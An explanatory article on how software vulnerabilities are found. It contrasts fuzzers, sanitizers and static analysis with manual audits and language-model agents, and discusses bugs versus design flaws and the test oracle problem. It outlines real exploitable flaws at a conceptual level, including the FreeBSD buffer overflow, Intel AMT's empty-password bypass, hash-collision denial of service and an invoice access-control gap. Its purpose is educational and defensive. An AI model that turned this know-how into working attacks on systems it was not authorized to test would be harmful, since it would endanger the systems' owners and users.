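# Software vulnerabilities that expert auditing finds and automated tools miss

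## How software vulnerabilities are found

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its security policy forbids. Programmers and designers usually introduce these weaknesses by accident, and attackers use them to steal data or take over machines. Security professionals try to find them first. Automated tools do much of this work, and the rest has long depended on people who read code and probe running systems. Whether tools or people find a vulnerability depends more on its type than on its severity.

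FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run, had a buffer overflow in its file-sharing service. One routine copied data from an incoming network packet into a 128-byte buffer in memory, starting 32 bytes in, which left room for 96 bytes. The length check before the copy allowed about 400, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes over whatever lay next in memory. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses this overflow to take full control of the server from anywhere on the internet. A memory checker flags such a copy as soon as it runs past the end of the buffer, and needs no information about file sharing or the purpose of FreeBSD to do so.

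In a hypothetical online shop, a customer opens the page for invoice 1042, which is hers, then changes the number in the address bar to 1043 and sees a stranger's invoice. The server confirms that she is logged in, but doesn't check that the invoice is hers before sending it. Nothing crashes and no error appears in any log. The same code would be correct for public notices, and is wrong here only because invoices are private, a fact about the business that quite possibly nobody wrote into the code.

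### What counts as a vulnerability

The closest thing to an official definition comes from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, which runs an international catalog of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps working). The definition also refers to conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" is important because the shop may have no document that forbids customers to read each other's invoices, but it still has that policy, and the page violates it.

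The people who maintain the catalog have no mechanical test for what belongs in it, so some cases require judgment. An insecure default setting generally counts as a vulnerability if its effect on security would surprise a user, but not if an authorized user made a well-documented change. Flooding a server with traffic does not normally count as a vulnerability in the server, though a lack of common defenses against flooding may.

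Each entry has a CVE identifier, which people use to make clear which vulnerability they are discussing. The FreeBSD overflow is CVE-2026-4747. Several hundred organizations can assign these identifiers, including software makers, open-source projects, researchers and companies that run bug bounties.

A CWE identifier names a type of weakness, not a particular case. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a list started in 2006 by the American research organization MITRE. It has since grown, by Fasold's count, to nearly 1,000 software weaknesses. CWE-680, for instance, is an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow. A calculation produces a number too large for its storage, the number wraps round to a small one, and the program sets aside too little memory. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records. The list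 covers errors in code as well as errors of architecture and design, which would remain even if programmers carried out the design perfectly.

### Fuzzers and sanitizers

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Researchers fuzz FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, by feeding it millions of randomly generated video files. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further, which gets them deeper into the program than purely random inputs would.

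The method depends on a visible failure, but memory errors are often invisible. A write that goes a few bytes past the end of a buffer may damage a neighboring value and leave the program running. The program may then fail an hour later somewhere else, or never. Sanitizers are run-time checkers that turn these hidden errors into immediate, visible failures. The one most often mentioned in this context was built at Google by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, who describe it in *AddressSanitizer*.

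The tool keeps a map of the program's memory, with one byte in the map for every 8 bytes of ordinary memory. A zero means that the program may use all 8 bytes, a number *k* from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first *k*, and a negative number means that it may use none. The tool surrounds each object in memory with forbidden padding. When the program frees a block of memory, the tool marks the block forbidden and delays its reuse. The compiler inserts a check of the map before each read or write.

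Suppose a program has a 10-byte array that starts on an 8-byte boundary. The map holds 0 for the first 8 bytes and 2 for the next 8, because only the first 2 bytes of that second group belong to the array. A write to the tenth byte is allowed because it touches the second byte of the group. A write to the eleventh touches the third, so the program stops and reports the exact instruction at fault.

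These checks slowed benchmark programs by 73% on average in the original tests, and LLVM's current *AddressSanitizer* documentation gives a typical slowdown of about twofold. The tool found over 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. It can miss a write that lands far beyond its own array and inside another valid object, because the map marks the memory there as valid. Serebryany and colleagues report no false alarms after they fixed some early conflicts with compilers and operating systems. A few programs read stray memory on purpose, and programmers can exempt the functions that do so, which was necessary only once in Chromium.

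Crash bugs suit automation because the rules they break have almost no exceptions, so a tool can recognize a violation in any program. They can still be hard to find. FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder numbers the slices of each frame and uses the value 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets that number, and the decoder writes outside its memory. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame. The flaw became exploitable in 2010, and according to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it for 16 years. A sanitizer would have caught the bad write the first time it happened, but no test file had triggered it.

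### Static analysis

Static analysis searches code for defects without running it. Early tools did little more than look for the names of dangerous functions, which Microsoft's *source code analysis tools overview* compares to searching for them in a code editor. Later tools trace how data flows through a program and the order in which its steps can run.

SQL injection is a good example of a vulnerability that data-flow tracing can find. Suppose a web page takes a name from a form and pastes it into a database command. An attacker can enter text that the database reads as part of the command, and use it to read or delete data. To find this flaw, a static analyzer marks all outside input as untrusted, follows it through assignments and function calls, and raises an alarm if it can reach a database command without passing through a step that makes it harmless. Someone has to write this rule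 only once, and it works for practically every web application, because almost none are meant to let outsiders write database commands.

The same analyzer would raise no alarm on the shop's invoice page. The invoice number comes from outside and reaches the database, but the programmer handled it properly, so there is no injection. However, the page doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in user. A tool can look for that check only if something indicates that the page needs it, and many pages don't.

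The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes much of the standard guidance on web security, lists the same strengths and weaknesses in *Source Code Analysis Tools*. Static analyzers scale well and identify buffer overflows and SQL injection. They have difficulty finding flaws in authentication and access control and misuse of cryptography, and they produce many false alarms.

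Some such tools can do more than match crude patterns. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) note that the most sophisticated can verify that code faithfully implements a communication protocol. They also point out that verification always needs a reference to check against, whether a specification, a security policy or a list of common weaknesses. The tools come with this reference for memory errors and injection, but somebody who understands the shop would have to write one for the invoice page.

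### Penetration tests, audits and bug bounties

In a penetration test, an organization authorizes testers to attack its system as a real intruder might. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes the usual steps. The testers agree on the scope, gather information, scan the target with automated tools and by hand, try to exploit what they find (often by chaining several weaknesses together), and write a report with evidence and recommended fixes. The automated scanners send a website many known attack strings and look for responses that suggest a vulnerability.

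A manual audit is an expert's reading and probing of a system to find vulnerabilities, usually with access to the source code. It is called manual because a person decides where to look and whether what turns up is a flaw, though auditors routinely use fuzzers and analyzers. Auditors can't read everything with equal care, so Black and colleagues suggest first working out what an attacker would want, then reviewing by hand the small pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, that carry the most risk. Their example of a question for the reviewer is "does the software require authorization when it should?"

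A bug bounty pays outside researchers for valid vulnerability reports. The organization publishes what they may test and roughly what it will pay, and anyone who accepts the rules can take part. Unlike an auditor, who is normally paid for time spent, a bounty hunter is paid only for results. A report may come from a week of careful reading or from an overnight automated scan, so it is hard to use bounty figures to judge what people can find that tools can't.

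### The traditional claim and its two parts

Security practitioners have long held that people, aided by tools, find most vulnerabilities of certain classes, because finding them requires knowing what the system is for. The main examples are logic flaws, in which a system acts against its purpose or security model without any generally recognizable failure.

OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, part of an older edition of its testing guide, states that vulnerability scanners cannot detect business logic flaws and that tests for them cannot be automated. The work "remains a manual art" that relies on the tester's skill and knowledge of the complete business process. In one example, a customer starts a purchase, receives loyalty points, cancels the purchase, and may keep the points. Every step is a normal use of the site. For complex applications, OWASP advises testers to have the client walk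 them through the system before they begin, and to keep a direct line to the developers.

A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring and education site, similarly concluded that a scanner cannot replace a human tester, observing that programming frameworks increasingly block technical vulnerabilities by default but do nothing about logical ones. For *Business Logic Vulnerabilities in the Digital Era*, Metin, Wynn and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 publications and interviewed seven software practitioners, and found that detection had mostly been manual. These sources are good evidence of how people worked and what they believed, but weaker evidence of what tools could never do, because none of them measures the flaws that tools miss. OWASP's own page alternates between "not possible" and the milder claim that automated tools have difficulty processing context.

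The claim is about recognizing a flaw, not about how difficult the flaw is to find. Changing 1042 to 1043 takes a few seconds, and a curious customer might do it by accident, whereas experts missed the FFmpeg flaw for 16 years. The invoice flaw is different because someone who sees the resulting page still has to know that it is misbehaving.

Practitioners who wrote that such work resisted automation were thinking of fuzzers, scanners and static analyzers, which differ from language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model that reads code, runs tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. In the setup that Carlini and colleagues used at the AI company Anthropic, the model gets an isolated copy of a program with its source code and a paragraph of instructions that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms hypotheses about what might be wrong, and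 runs the program to test them, adding debugging output where that helps. It then either submits a bug report with a demonstration attack or reports that it found nothing. To spread the effort, the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then assign separate agents to different files, starting with the highest-rated.

Although all of that is automated, the agent can infer the purpose of code from the same clues a human auditor uses: function names, comments, documentation, and general knowledge of what shops and login pages are for. Carlini and colleagues report that their model reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does, and that it has found ways past login checks as well as memory errors. The OWASP page that lists access control among the weaknesses of static analyzers now also lists commercial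 AI scanners that are described as finding business logic flaws and broken authentication, though OWASP endorses none of them.

The traditional claim combines two claims: that finding these flaws requires some understanding of what the system is for, and that it requires a human. While only humans could understand a program's purpose, there was little reason to separate the two, and people treated evidence for either as evidence for both. The claims now need different tests. If an agent reads the shop's code, infers that invoices are private and reports the missing check, it shows that finding the flaw doesn't require a human, though it may still require understanding. To cast doubt on the need for understanding, a tool would have to find the invoice flaw without inferring the shop's purpose from the code or having that knowledge built into it by someone beforehand.

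## Implementation bugs, design flaws and logic flaws

Security writers usually sort vulnerabilities by the stage of development that introduced them. An implementation bug is an error made in turning a sound design into code. A design flaw is a weakness that would remain even if programmers implemented the design perfectly. Logic flaws, which produce no generally recognizable failure, can arise at either stage. The invoice page has a logic flaw whether the programmer forgot the ownership check or the designer never specified it.

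### Where the distinction comes from

The software security consultant Gary McGraw says he gave "bug" and "flaw" their separate meanings in *From the Ground Up* (2003), an article about a workshop he had chaired. In a later glossary, quoted in *Bugs and flaws* (Peterson, 2006), he reserved "bug" for fairly simple implementation errors and used "flaw" for defects of design or architecture. He wanted separate words because he thought the field paid too little attention to architecture.

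McGraw's magazine column *How Flawed Is Microsoft?* (2006) uses the Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s, as its main example of a design flaw. Microsoft deliberately let these files contain code that the computer would run while decoding the picture, so even a decoder that followed the format perfectly would run an attacker's code. Attackers later used the feature to install spyware and other malicious programs, on at least a million machines by some estimates.

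The idea that secure design needs its own rules is much older. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles and added two from physical security. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults require it to refuse access unless something grants permission. In *Bugs and flaws* (2006), McGraw drew on the same list when he described a programming interface that had become exposed over time with no login or permission check. He asked readers to name the principle involved, which is probably complete mediation.

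In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society founded a Center for Secure Design to shift some attention from bugs to flaws. Its first product was a list, *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014). The participants came from companies such as Google and Twitter and from several universities, and each had to bring flaws from their own development work, according to Threatpost's *IEEE Guides Software Architects Toward Secure Software Design*. The list gives advice, such as to validate all data explicitly and to use cryptography correctly. Under "authorize after you authenticate", Arce and colleagues point out that a bank card and PIN establish who a customer is, but don't entitle her to withdraw any amount she likes. They also warn against assuming that an app's buttons and menus limit what a user can send to the server, since an attacker can send it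 data directly.

### The half-and-half claim

McGraw has often said that security defects divide about evenly between bugs and flaws, and others repeat the figure. McGraw's (2006) book chapter *Architectural Risk Analysis* opens by stating that design flaws account for 50% of security problems, with no source beside the claim. The Windows Metafile column gives the ratio as "about half-half", and its only support is that McGraw had discussed the division many times with Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft. BetaNews' *The top 10 security software design flaws and how to avoid them* reports that McGraw used the 50% figure again at the launch of the 2014 list.

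An undated quotation from McGraw on the website of Lattix, a company that sells tools for analyzing software architecture, provides a somewhat firmer basis. He says that Microsoft classed more than 50% of the problems it found in a security push as architectural, and that data from his consultancy, Cigital, showed a split of 60% flaws and 40% bugs. The quotation doesn't include the number of defects or the rule for sorting them. In a mailing-list message, McGraw (2009) wrote that he had asked his staff for a collection of flaws some time before and had "not seen anything yet".

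The security firm @stake assessed 45 e-business applications for its clients and found nearly 500 significant defects, 70% of which it attributed to design, according to InternetNews' *@stake*. Wysopal (2004), in *Looking for good software security stats*, adds that most were web applications, so the share may be quite different in operating systems or video decoders. It's also unclear what @stake meant by design. Its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, told Fisher (2002), in *Programs Design Is No. 1 Cause for Flaws*, that most of the problems lay in design, but his example was buffer overflow attacks, which McGraw counts as bugs. In a mailing list reply, someone signing as Andrew, apparently the study's author, said it was too early to tell whether these were the right numbers.

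Slides by Cigital (2004) classed "untrusted input problems" as bugs. Ten years later, Arce, McGraw and colleagues treated validation of untrusted input as a design topic and named memory corruption as one result of neglecting it. Reclassifying that one group of defects could change the ratio of bugs to flaws a lot. The half-and-half figure is best read as an experienced consultant's impression that design mistakes are common, rather than as a measurement, and the @stake count supports that impression.

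### Would a perfect implementation still be exploitable?

According to OWASP's description of insecure design, which Cornucopia's *Insecure Design* reproduces, a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because the designers never created the control needed to stop the attack. A vulnerability is therefore a design flaw if the attack would still work after programmers had implemented the design without a mistake. The Windows Metafile vulnerability meets this test, but the FreeBSD overflow does not, at least if the design called for a length check that matched the buffer.

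Critics attacked the distinction over that last condition in a long argument on the Secure Coding mailing list in February 2006. If a detailed design document for FreeBSD had given the limit as 400 bytes, the programmer who typed 400 would have implemented the design perfectly, and the same overflow would be a design flaw. Crocker (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, extended this view and regarded coding errors as low-level design errors. Crispin Cowan, quoted by Williams (2006) in *Bugs and flaws*, called "bug" and "flaw" exact synonyms. Williams argued that requirements, architecture, design and code are all models of one thing, each less abstract than the last, so a single problem can be present in all of them.

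No natural boundary separates design from code, as the objection holds. The test gives a definite answer only relative to a particular design, and in many projects nobody can say what the design is. McGraw (2011) complained that too few software products have written requirements. If the shop has a document that limits customers to their own invoices, the missing check is an implementation bug. If the document says that the page should show whichever invoice is specified in the address, the page has a design flaw. If no document says who owns what, the answer depends on which unwritten design we attribute to the shop. McGraw's slides in *How to avoid the top ten software security flaws* call forgetting to authenticate the user "the easiest flaw in the world", though many programmers would call it a forgotten line of code.

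Ambiguous specifications cause a different difficulty. Under the standard for JSON, a common text format for data, the names in a record should be unique, but the standard doesn't specify what a program must do if one appears twice. The database CouchDB used two separate JSON parsers. A vulnerability disclosed in 2017 let an attacker register a new user with two "roles" entries, the first claiming administrator rights and the second empty. The code that checked the registration used the second entry and accepted it. The code that later determined what the user could do used the first, and treated the attacker as an administrator. The standard allows both readings. The test therefore points to a design flaw, and McGraw also classes ambiguous specifications as flaws, but the test doesn't establish whether the fault lies in the standard or in CouchDB's decision to use two parsers.

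Despite this objection, the distinction between bugs and flaws is still useful, mostly for deciding how to repair a vulnerability after somebody has found it. In *Bugs and flaws*, Steven (2006), a colleague of McGraw's, admitted that he had no sure way to place a vulnerability on the continuum between the two. In practice, he treated a problem that recurred throughout an application as a flaw and fixed it in the design, and treated one with an obvious quick fix as a bug. When both applied, he recommended the quick fix followed by a wider analysis, because a team that files a missing permission check as a bug will repair one page and may miss the same mistake on others.

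### Can a tool recognize the violation?

McGraw also wrote in *Architectural Risk Analysis* that automated code analysis tends to focus on bugs, while finding flaws takes human expertise, because "you can't find design defects by staring at code". Steven disagreed because he had opened a single file of a web application and seen that its lead developer had not thought enough about authorization. Brian Chess, who worked at a company that made static analyzers, gave an example of a design flaw that a tool can find. A static analyzer can easily flag a line of Java that requests a key for DES, an old and weak cipher, and the programmer may have written that line exactly as the design required.

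McGraw answered Chess with the exposed interface and asked how a static analysis tool could find an error of omission. Whether a tool can find an error has little to do with the stage at which the error entered. The weak cipher is easy to flag because practically no new program should use DES. The missing check on the interface is as hard to flag as the one on the invoice page, because some interfaces are meant to be public. So a second question, independent of when the error entered, is whether someone could recognize the violation without knowing the system's purpose. The two questions give four combinations, and each has real cases.

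| | Recognizable without knowing the purpose | Recognizable only by knowing the purpose (logic flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| **Implementation bug** | FreeBSD's file-sharing service writes past the end of a buffer | Intel AMT accepts an empty password response |
| **Design flaw** | Web servers stall on form fields chosen to collide in a hash table | Yahoo resets a password for anyone who can answer personal questions |

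Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT) lets administrators control office computers remotely, even when the operating system is not running. To log in, a browser sends a 32-character string computed from the password and a random challenge, and AMT compares this response with the one it expects. Intel's code compared only as many characters as the received response contained, when it should have compared the full length of the expected one. If an attacker sent an empty response, AMT compared zero characters, found no difference and let the attacker in as administrator. Researchers at the security company Embedi found the mistake, and Intel disclosed it in May 2017.

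This was a small implementation bug in a sound login design. A sanitizer would not report it, because comparing zero characters is legal and damages no memory. A fuzzer that happened to send an empty response would get what looked like an ordinary successful login. A static analyzer could warn whenever outside input sets the length of a comparison, but the same code would be correct in a search box that matches the beginnings of words. Somebody would still have to know that this comparison guards a login.

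Hash-collision attacks, by contrast, exploit a design flaw that a tool can detect. A hash table stores items in numbered slots and uses a formula to calculate each item's slot from its name. If the formula is fixed and public, an attacker can work out thousands of names that all land in the same slot. The program then compares each new name with every name already there, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* names, or about 50 million for 10,000 names. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described such attacks in 2003. In 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that PHP, Java and several other web platforms stored the fields of a submitted form in such tables, so one request could occupy a server for minutes. The programmers had implemented the tables correctly, and the usual remedy was to change the design by mixing a secret random number into the formula. A tool can notice the problem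 in any program by measuring running time against the size of the input. Someone has to decide how slow is too slow, so the signal is less clear than a bad memory write, but that decision doesn't require knowing what the form is for.

In September 2008, a college student used Yahoo's password-reset page to get into the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice president. The page asked for her birth date, her postal code and where she had met her husband, all of which he could find or guess from public information. The page worked as its designers intended. The software could not distinguish his visit from one by Palin after forgetting her password, and only someone who knows that the questions are supposed to keep strangers out can recognize the weakness.

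Recognizability is a better predictor of which tools can help than stage of origin. Sanitizers and timing measurements help with the cases in the left column, even though one is a coding error and the other a design decision. Neither tool helps with the cases on the right. McGraw's rule works as well as it does because recognizability and stage of origin tend to be related. Many coding errors break rules that hold for all programs, whereas many design decisions concern what a particular system is for. Arce and colleagues come close to the same conclusion in their advice on validating data. They write that if unchecked input can push a program through steps its programmer never intended, the resulting vulnerabilities are usually specific to the application, so general-purpose tools have trouble detecting them.

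### The OWASP and CWE lists

OWASP added Insecure Design to its Top 10, a widely used ranking of web application risks, in 2021. The category fell from fourth place to sixth (A06) in 2025, which shoulder.dev's *Insecure Design* attributes partly to noticeable improvements in the industry's design work. OWASP defines the category by missing or ineffective controls and keeps it separate from faulty implementation. Its broken access control category covers missing ownership checks, whether they were left out in design or in code.

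The CWE catalog can trace a weakness to more than one phase of development, and its entry for missing authorization lists both design and implementation. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* lists the 39 weaknesses that OWASP assigned to Insecure Design in its 2025 ranking. Some clearly belong there, such as leaving the enforcement of security to the user's device. Others look like coding errors, including function calls with the wrong arguments and race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Cigital's slides had classed race conditions as bugs. MITRE notes that the assignments need improvement and forbids using the category to label actual vulnerabilities.

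The category is too mixed to be of much use in choosing tools. One of the 39 weaknesses is the use of a dangerous function, which the earliest static analyzers could find by searching for the function's name. Another is the failure to make users complete the steps of a process in the required order, such as paying before the goods ship. A tool or a person has to know the required order to find that weakness.

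## Why a logic flaw gives no automatic failure signal

A test has to run a program and then decide whether it did the right thing. Testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle. Fuzzers can generate millions of inputs, but a run can't reveal a flaw unless an oracle can judge the result.

### The oracle problem

*On Testing Non-testable Programs* (Elaine Weyuker, 1982) argues that testers often cannot find out a program's correct output, although much testing theory of the time assumed they always could. Lecture slides from COINSE, a South Korean research group, list three types of program for which the assumption fails: those that compute an answer nobody has yet, those that produce so much output that checking it all is impractical, and those that testers misunderstand and so judge wrongly. Testers can sometimes reject an answer without knowing the right one. For example, they can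 reject a cosine of 3 because no angle has that cosine.

The invoice page is a slightly different case because anyone who works at the shop knows the right answer, and only the testing tool lacks it.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts oracles by where they come from. A specified oracle comes from a formal description of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from other material, such as documentation or an older version of the program. An implicit oracle needs neither, because it detects obvious faults such as crashes. When none of these is good enough, a person judges the program's behavior using informal expectations and knowledge of the field. Of the 694 publications in the survey's collection, 317 concern specified oracles and only 76 concern implicit ones. Yet Barr and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners seldom write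 specifications and existing ones soon go out of date.

In a simplified version of their definition, an oracle is a function *O*(*x*, *b*) that takes an input *x* and the observed behavior *b* and returns pass or fail. The behavior can include anything a tester can measure, such as output or running time. A sanitizer uses this oracle:

*O*(*x*, *b*) = fail if *b* includes an access to forbidden memory, and pass otherwise.

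The invoice page needs this one:

*O*(*x*, *b*) = fail if *b* includes an invoice that belongs to anyone other than the customer who sent *x*, and pass otherwise.

The sanitizer's oracle works unchanged for FreeBSD, FFmpeg and the shop. The invoice oracle depends on an invariant (a property that the system should always keep true) that is specific to one system. It doesn't apply to a video decoder, and even within the shop it would be wrong for the accounts department, whose staff need to read everybody's invoices. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) makes the same distinction between universal properties, such as memory safety, and "arbitrary properties" of a single program, such as a rule that each voter votes only once.

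Barr and colleagues also compare real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. They call an oracle complete if it passes all correct behavior, and sound if all the behavior it passes is correct. A sanitizer is very nearly complete because it hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it is far from sound because it passes the stranger's invoice and any other logic flaw that leaves memory intact. A long fuzzing run without failures is therefore decent evidence about memory errors but almost none about whether users can read each other's invoices.

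### Violations that no single run reveals

The invoice oracle needs only one run, but some security requirements can be checked only by comparing two. Suppose someone enters a neighbor's email address in the password-reset form on a clinic's website. If the neighbor has been a patient, the page replies that it has sent a link. Otherwise, it replies that it doesn't recognize the address. Either reply looks normal on its own. But the visitor typed the same thing in both cases, so the difference between the replies reveals whether the neighbor has been a patient, which should be secret.

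Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). They call the record of one run a trace. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set, so a single bad trace is enough to refute it. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, which means that it accepts or rejects the whole collection of runs that a system can produce. For a program without randomness, the rule that no secret influences public output becomes:

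For any two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂, if their public inputs are equal, then their public outputs are equal.

The function *O*(*x*, *b*) cannot express this rule because it takes only one input and one behavior at a time. A tool can still check the rule by running two copies of the program with different secrets and treating any difference in public output as a failure. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this kind of reduction works whenever a fixed number of runs is enough to expose a violation.

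Somebody still has to tell the tool which data are secret and which leaks are acceptable. A tool that rejected any output that depends on a secret would reject every password login page, because the page reveals whether a guessed password was right.

### Borrowing an answer from another program

Testers who lack a full oracle can often find a partial one. One example is differential testing, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) defines as running two programs that should agree and treating any disagreement as a possible bug.

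An older version of a text-search library for the Rust programming language mishandled the pattern ".abb|b", which matches either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". In the text "zabb", the library should have returned all four letters, but it returned only "b". Nothing crashed, and one programmer's fuzzer missed the bug because it had no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an answer was correct. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends writing a second, slower version of such an algorithm and comparing the answers. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote to do this found the bug and one other, though matklad admits that this is weak evidence because the target was known in advance.

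The best-known security example concerns the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Software has to check many rules before it trusts a certificate, and if it wrongly accepts a forged one, the user sees a normal secure connection. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Chad Brubaker, Suman Jana and colleagues collected about 243,000 real certificates from the internet and randomly recombined their parts into some 8 million new ones, which they called frankencerts. They ran these through several popular SSL/TLS libraries and looked for cases where one library accepted a certificate that another rejected.

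The researchers found 208 distinct discrepancies, many of which came from serious vulnerabilities. MatrixSSL and GnuTLS let any server with a valid certificate in an old format act as a certificate authority, so its owner could issue fake certificates for any website. The researchers didn't have to write an oracle for certificate validation, which would have amounted to writing another library. However, a disagreement between libraries doesn't show which one is wrong, so they had to read the standards to find out.

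This method cannot detect a mistake that all the libraries share. If every library accepts a certificate it should reject, their results match and the test passes. Shared mistakes are quite likely, because programmers read the same ambiguous standards and find the same passages hard. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, 27 people independently wrote a program to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Mughal and Bilal therefore treat an independently developed reference as the strongest kind, and agreement among several programs written by the same language model as the weakest.

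The shop's more basic problem is that no second program follows its rules. A tester can still compare the program with itself using a metamorphic relation, a rule that connects the results of related runs. For example, sin(π − *x*) should equal sin(*x*) for every *x*, which a tester can check without knowing either correct value. However, a broken function that always returns 0 also passes this test.

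In the shop, a tester might require that sorting a list of invoices by date doesn't change which invoices appear. This test would catch a page that shows extra invoices only when sorted, but would miss a page that always shows everyone's invoices. The tester can choose a better relation, such as one that compares the responses to two accounts, but has to know that the accounts should see different invoices.

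### Writing the invariant down

In property-based testing, a tester states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates inputs to search for a counterexample. In Anthropic's example, converting data to JSON text and back should return the original data. Good rules are hard to think of and require knowledge of the program, which is the main reason the method is less popular than testing individual examples.

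*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gave this part of the work to a language-model agent. The agent reads a Python library's code and documentation, proposes rules, writes tests for them and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the test was wrong before reporting a bug. It is instructed to test only the code's intended behavior, judging by documentation, comments and how other code uses it.

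The agent examined 933 modules from 100 popular packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that a language model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. The rate for all 984 is probably lower, because the sample left out the lowest-scored 20%. The two reviewers disagreed fairly often before they discussed their verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

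One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Random numbers from the Wald distribution should never be negative, but rounding errors sometimes made them so. The maintainers accepted a fix. No general-purpose tool would flag a negative number as an error. Another report was about a function that returns the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date was always a Sunday and found years in the Julian calendar when it wasn't. The maintainers said this was intended, because of differences between calendar systems, but conceded that it was confusing.

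Maaz and colleagues call this problem intent ambiguity, since the agent can't tell a deliberate oddity from a mistake. Restricting the agent to documented claims reduces such false alarms but weakens security testing, because an agent that followed the instruction strictly would have no reason to test an unwritten rule, such as one that keeps the shop's invoices private.

### Inferring the invariant from normal use

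Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, infers invariants without using any documentation. It records the values of variables at the start and end of each procedure while the program's tests run. It checks these values against many simple patterns, such as *x* > 0, *x* = *y* or "this list is in order". It drops a pattern as soon as one run violates it, and reports the surviving patterns that are unlikely to be coincidences.

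If the customers in the shop's tests open only their own invoices, Daikon could report that the invoice's owner always equals the logged-in user. A request for invoice 1043 would then break that rule. Viktoria Felmetsger and colleagues developed this idea in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010). Their tool, Waler, used Daikon to infer rules from the normal operation of web applications, then searched the code for paths that could violate them. It found previously unknown logic flaws.

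Waler is a partial exception to the claim that finding logic flaws requires understanding what a system is for. The tool did not represent concepts such as invoices or customers. But the people who produced the normal runs knew how to use the applications, and the researchers filtered the inferred rules using their own knowledge of how web applications usually work.

The method also goes wrong easily. If the tests include an accountant who reads other people's invoices, Daikon won't infer the ownership rule. If every invoice in the tests has a number above 1,000, Daikon may propose that as a rule. If the tests include a customer reading a stranger's invoice, Daikon will treat the flaw as normal behavior. Someone has to sort the useful rules from the accidental ones, and *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017) cites earlier research in which users struggled to judge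 whether generated invariants were correct.

Engineers can build an oracle by hand for an invariant that is important enough. Site isolation is a browser defense that puts different websites in separate processes, so that an attacker who takes over a malicious page's process still can't read data from the visitor's bank. A central process must reject any request from one site's process for another site's data. If it wrongly accepts one, it delivers the data just as it would for a legitimate request.

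*How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) uses ways around site isolation as a case study in building oracles for fuzzers. Such an oracle could, for example, label data with the site it belongs to and stop the browser whenever that data reaches the wrong process. A fuzzer could then detect the flaw as easily as a crash. The effort is worthwhile for a browser with billions of users, but the same oracle would not help find the flaw in the invoice page, or even one in the browser's password manager.

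### Anthropic's test on 21 known logic bugs

If logic flaws are hard to find because the invariant is missing, supplying it should make them much easier to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) tested this with language models. The paper uses "logic bugs" to mean behavior that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

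The researchers used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed, all disclosed between 2016 and 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and the rest from two compression libraries, three from zstd and one from Brotli. The model received the code from before each fix. In the blind trials it had to infer the invariant from the code, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it.

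The experiment compared four methods, all using the model Claude Mythos 5:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove that the code is correct, and each point where the proof fails suggests a bug.
- In fuzzing with a language model's help, the model writes checks for the fuzzer to use as it generates inputs.
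- Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of actual values, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and has a solver look for an input that meets them. Here the model directed the process.

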